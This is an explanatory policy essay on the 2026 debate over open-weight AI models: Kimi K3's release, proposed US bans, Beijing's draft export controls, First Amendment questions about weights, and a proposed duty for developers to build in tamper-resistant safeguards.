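On 16 July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day the model overtook Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for front-end coding (programming what website visitors see). AKE's *China* (2026) reports that on several broader measures it came third among model families, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

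Reports then emerged that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and 20 other companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), an open letter against restrictions. They argued that open models let businesses and universities use AI cheaply and avoid dependence on one supplier, and that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but did not think this justified a prohibition.

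Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Within days, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never sought one. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that a ban on business use would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

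Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He expected distillation to bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but no closer.

Neither Amodei nor the signatories wanted a ban, and both favoured targeted action against improper distillation. They disagree about whether openness makes the world safer. The signatories think wide access helps people find and repair flaws. Amodei thinks that in biology openness is at least as likely to make the world less safe, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years. He wants tests before release to settle the question. Both sides also have money at stake, because Anthropic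 sells access to hosted models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own.

Critics of restriction give more weight to its effects abroad. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open systems would favour closed ones at home and let other countries lead in open models. The June order had already given foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan expects that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open models, "at least on the margin".

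The US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that it had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Officials and companies were relying instead on limits on government purchases, support for American open models and technical defences against distillation. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. On 4 November, Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, was still asking whether anyone could implement a ban.

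### Beijing's draft controls

The Chinese government also had doubts. In early July, its commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, or even forbidding their public release, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Wire China. Days later, President Xi Jinping praised open source in a speech that also called for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

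Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a three-tier system in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

On 16 October China's government published draft changes to its list of controlled exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces.

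Beijing's draft is nearly the reverse of American practice. It would restrict the export of some models but let foreigners keep querying models hosted in China. In June, Washington restricted access to hosted models but not to published weights. The Chinese approach fits the technology better, because a host can still cut off a foreign user later.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing's long support for open models may be shifting and considers what that means for countries seeking control over their own AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads it as a warning that Beijing can stop the release of open models, not a decision to do so. Businesses that built products on Chinese models could keep the versions they have but might not get the next one.

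### What a delay of three months can achieve

By Raschka's figures, the best open model trails hosted models by 93 days, and the best American open model trails them by 177. A ban that removed every Chinese open model from the world would therefore have widened the gap by at most 84 days. An American ban would not have removed them, and users outside the United States would have noticed no difference.

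Speed matters a great deal in hacking. R Street's *Model Panic* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April, found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser and others that had been in widely used software for decades. It asks whether restricting one provider controls the ability to find such flaws or only determines who gets it easily.

People who repair such flaws could gain a little more time. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily show their strongest models to the US government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Together with the 93 days, this might give the people who maintain a browser about four months to fix the flaws a new model can find, if the government or the developer tells them. Many could finish in that time, but hospitals and factories that run old equipment often take much longer to install a fix.

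Illinois, by contrast, passed its law in July 2026, and its audits begin in 2028, a wait more than five times as long as the gap. Just Security similarly wrote in August that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

### Are weights speech?

A law that required a licence to publish weights would face a challenge under the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get permission before they speak. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned the same kind of encryption controls that Netscape had obeyed. In that case, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

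Weights are a harder case. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they are mainly instructions to a machine, whereas people use source code to explain things to one another. A different Lawfare article argues that language models are models of expression itself and have a clear claim to the strongest protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's answers are not messages from one human to another, since its makers may reject them, though some laws could still go too far.

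Rozenshtein seems to have the stronger argument here, for a reason Lessig's work suggests. Nobody can read a list of weights and learn what its author thinks. But researchers publish weights so that others can check their findings, and a court might protect publication for that purpose even if it did not protect the weights themselves.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. American law already has a model in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which requires a film censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a refusal and carry the burden of proof there. The June letter to Anthropic, which was secret and gave no details of the danger, would fall far short of that standard.

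### Lost research, and developers in other countries

A ban would considerably harm research. O'Brien and colleagues could test filtered training data because they had full control of the models, and TamperBench needed 21 sets of weights. Without open models, outsiders would have to rely on a developer's own claims about how well its safeguards resist tampering. Customers would also lose the ability to keep a model after its provider withdraws access. Fable's customers lost access between 11 and 13 June, while businesses that had downloaded a model kept theirs.

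A duty to test is much less burdensome than a ban, and lawmakers can limit it to the most capable models, as Amodei suggests, so that start-ups and universities stay exempt. The cut-off is difficult to choose because a high one leaves out models like gpt-oss-120b, while a low one covers the academic teams the exemption is meant to protect.

Another objection is that foreign developers will ignore the law. Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory reviews have no force unless models that fail are banned, then quotes the reporter Tony Peng's reply that published weights are "shared globally in minutes" and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Peng is right about enforcement after publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues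 that export controls still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are one possible chokepoint, since a developer needs many of them to produce the weights.

Chinese law can also reach Moonshot, which has offices in Beijing. The Chinese government can forbid a release before it happens, a power the draft export list would strengthen. Amodei concedes that safety tests would work only if they were global and included China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because an epidemic would threaten China too. This is only a hope, but China's proposed tiers suggest that its officials have noticed the same danger.

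### A legal duty to build in safeguards

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that the more risk a model poses in testing, the more safety its developer should have to demonstrate before releasing the weights. If a legislature adopted this and required lasting safeguards, a regulator could set a budget for tampering, have specialists spend it on attacking the model, and allow release only if the altered version stayed below a set level of danger. OpenAI did something close to this when it attacked its own gpt-oss.

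Under such a duty, the built-in limit would replace a rule addressed to millions of users, most of whom no regulator could find. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen, nobody needs to check whether the people who download it are misusing it that way, at least until one of them pays to train it to do so.

However, this built-in limit would exist because of a rule addressed to developers. They have little commercial reason to filter their data thoroughly, even though filtering costs little, and Stability AI relaxed its own filter when users complained. American telephone companies similarly had little commercial reason to build networks that the police could tap, and Congress required them to do so.

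The comparison with telephones is imperfect because engineers knew how to build a network with a tap, whereas nobody yet knows how to build a model that can write good software but cannot be retrained to attack it. Amodei mentions early research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts, which may help. Until such a method works, a developer could meet a strict duty on biology by filtering, but might have to keep the weights private to meet one on hacking. The duty would then be an ordinary ban on release, enforced by a penalty, and for Kimi K3 a Chinese regulator would have to impose it.
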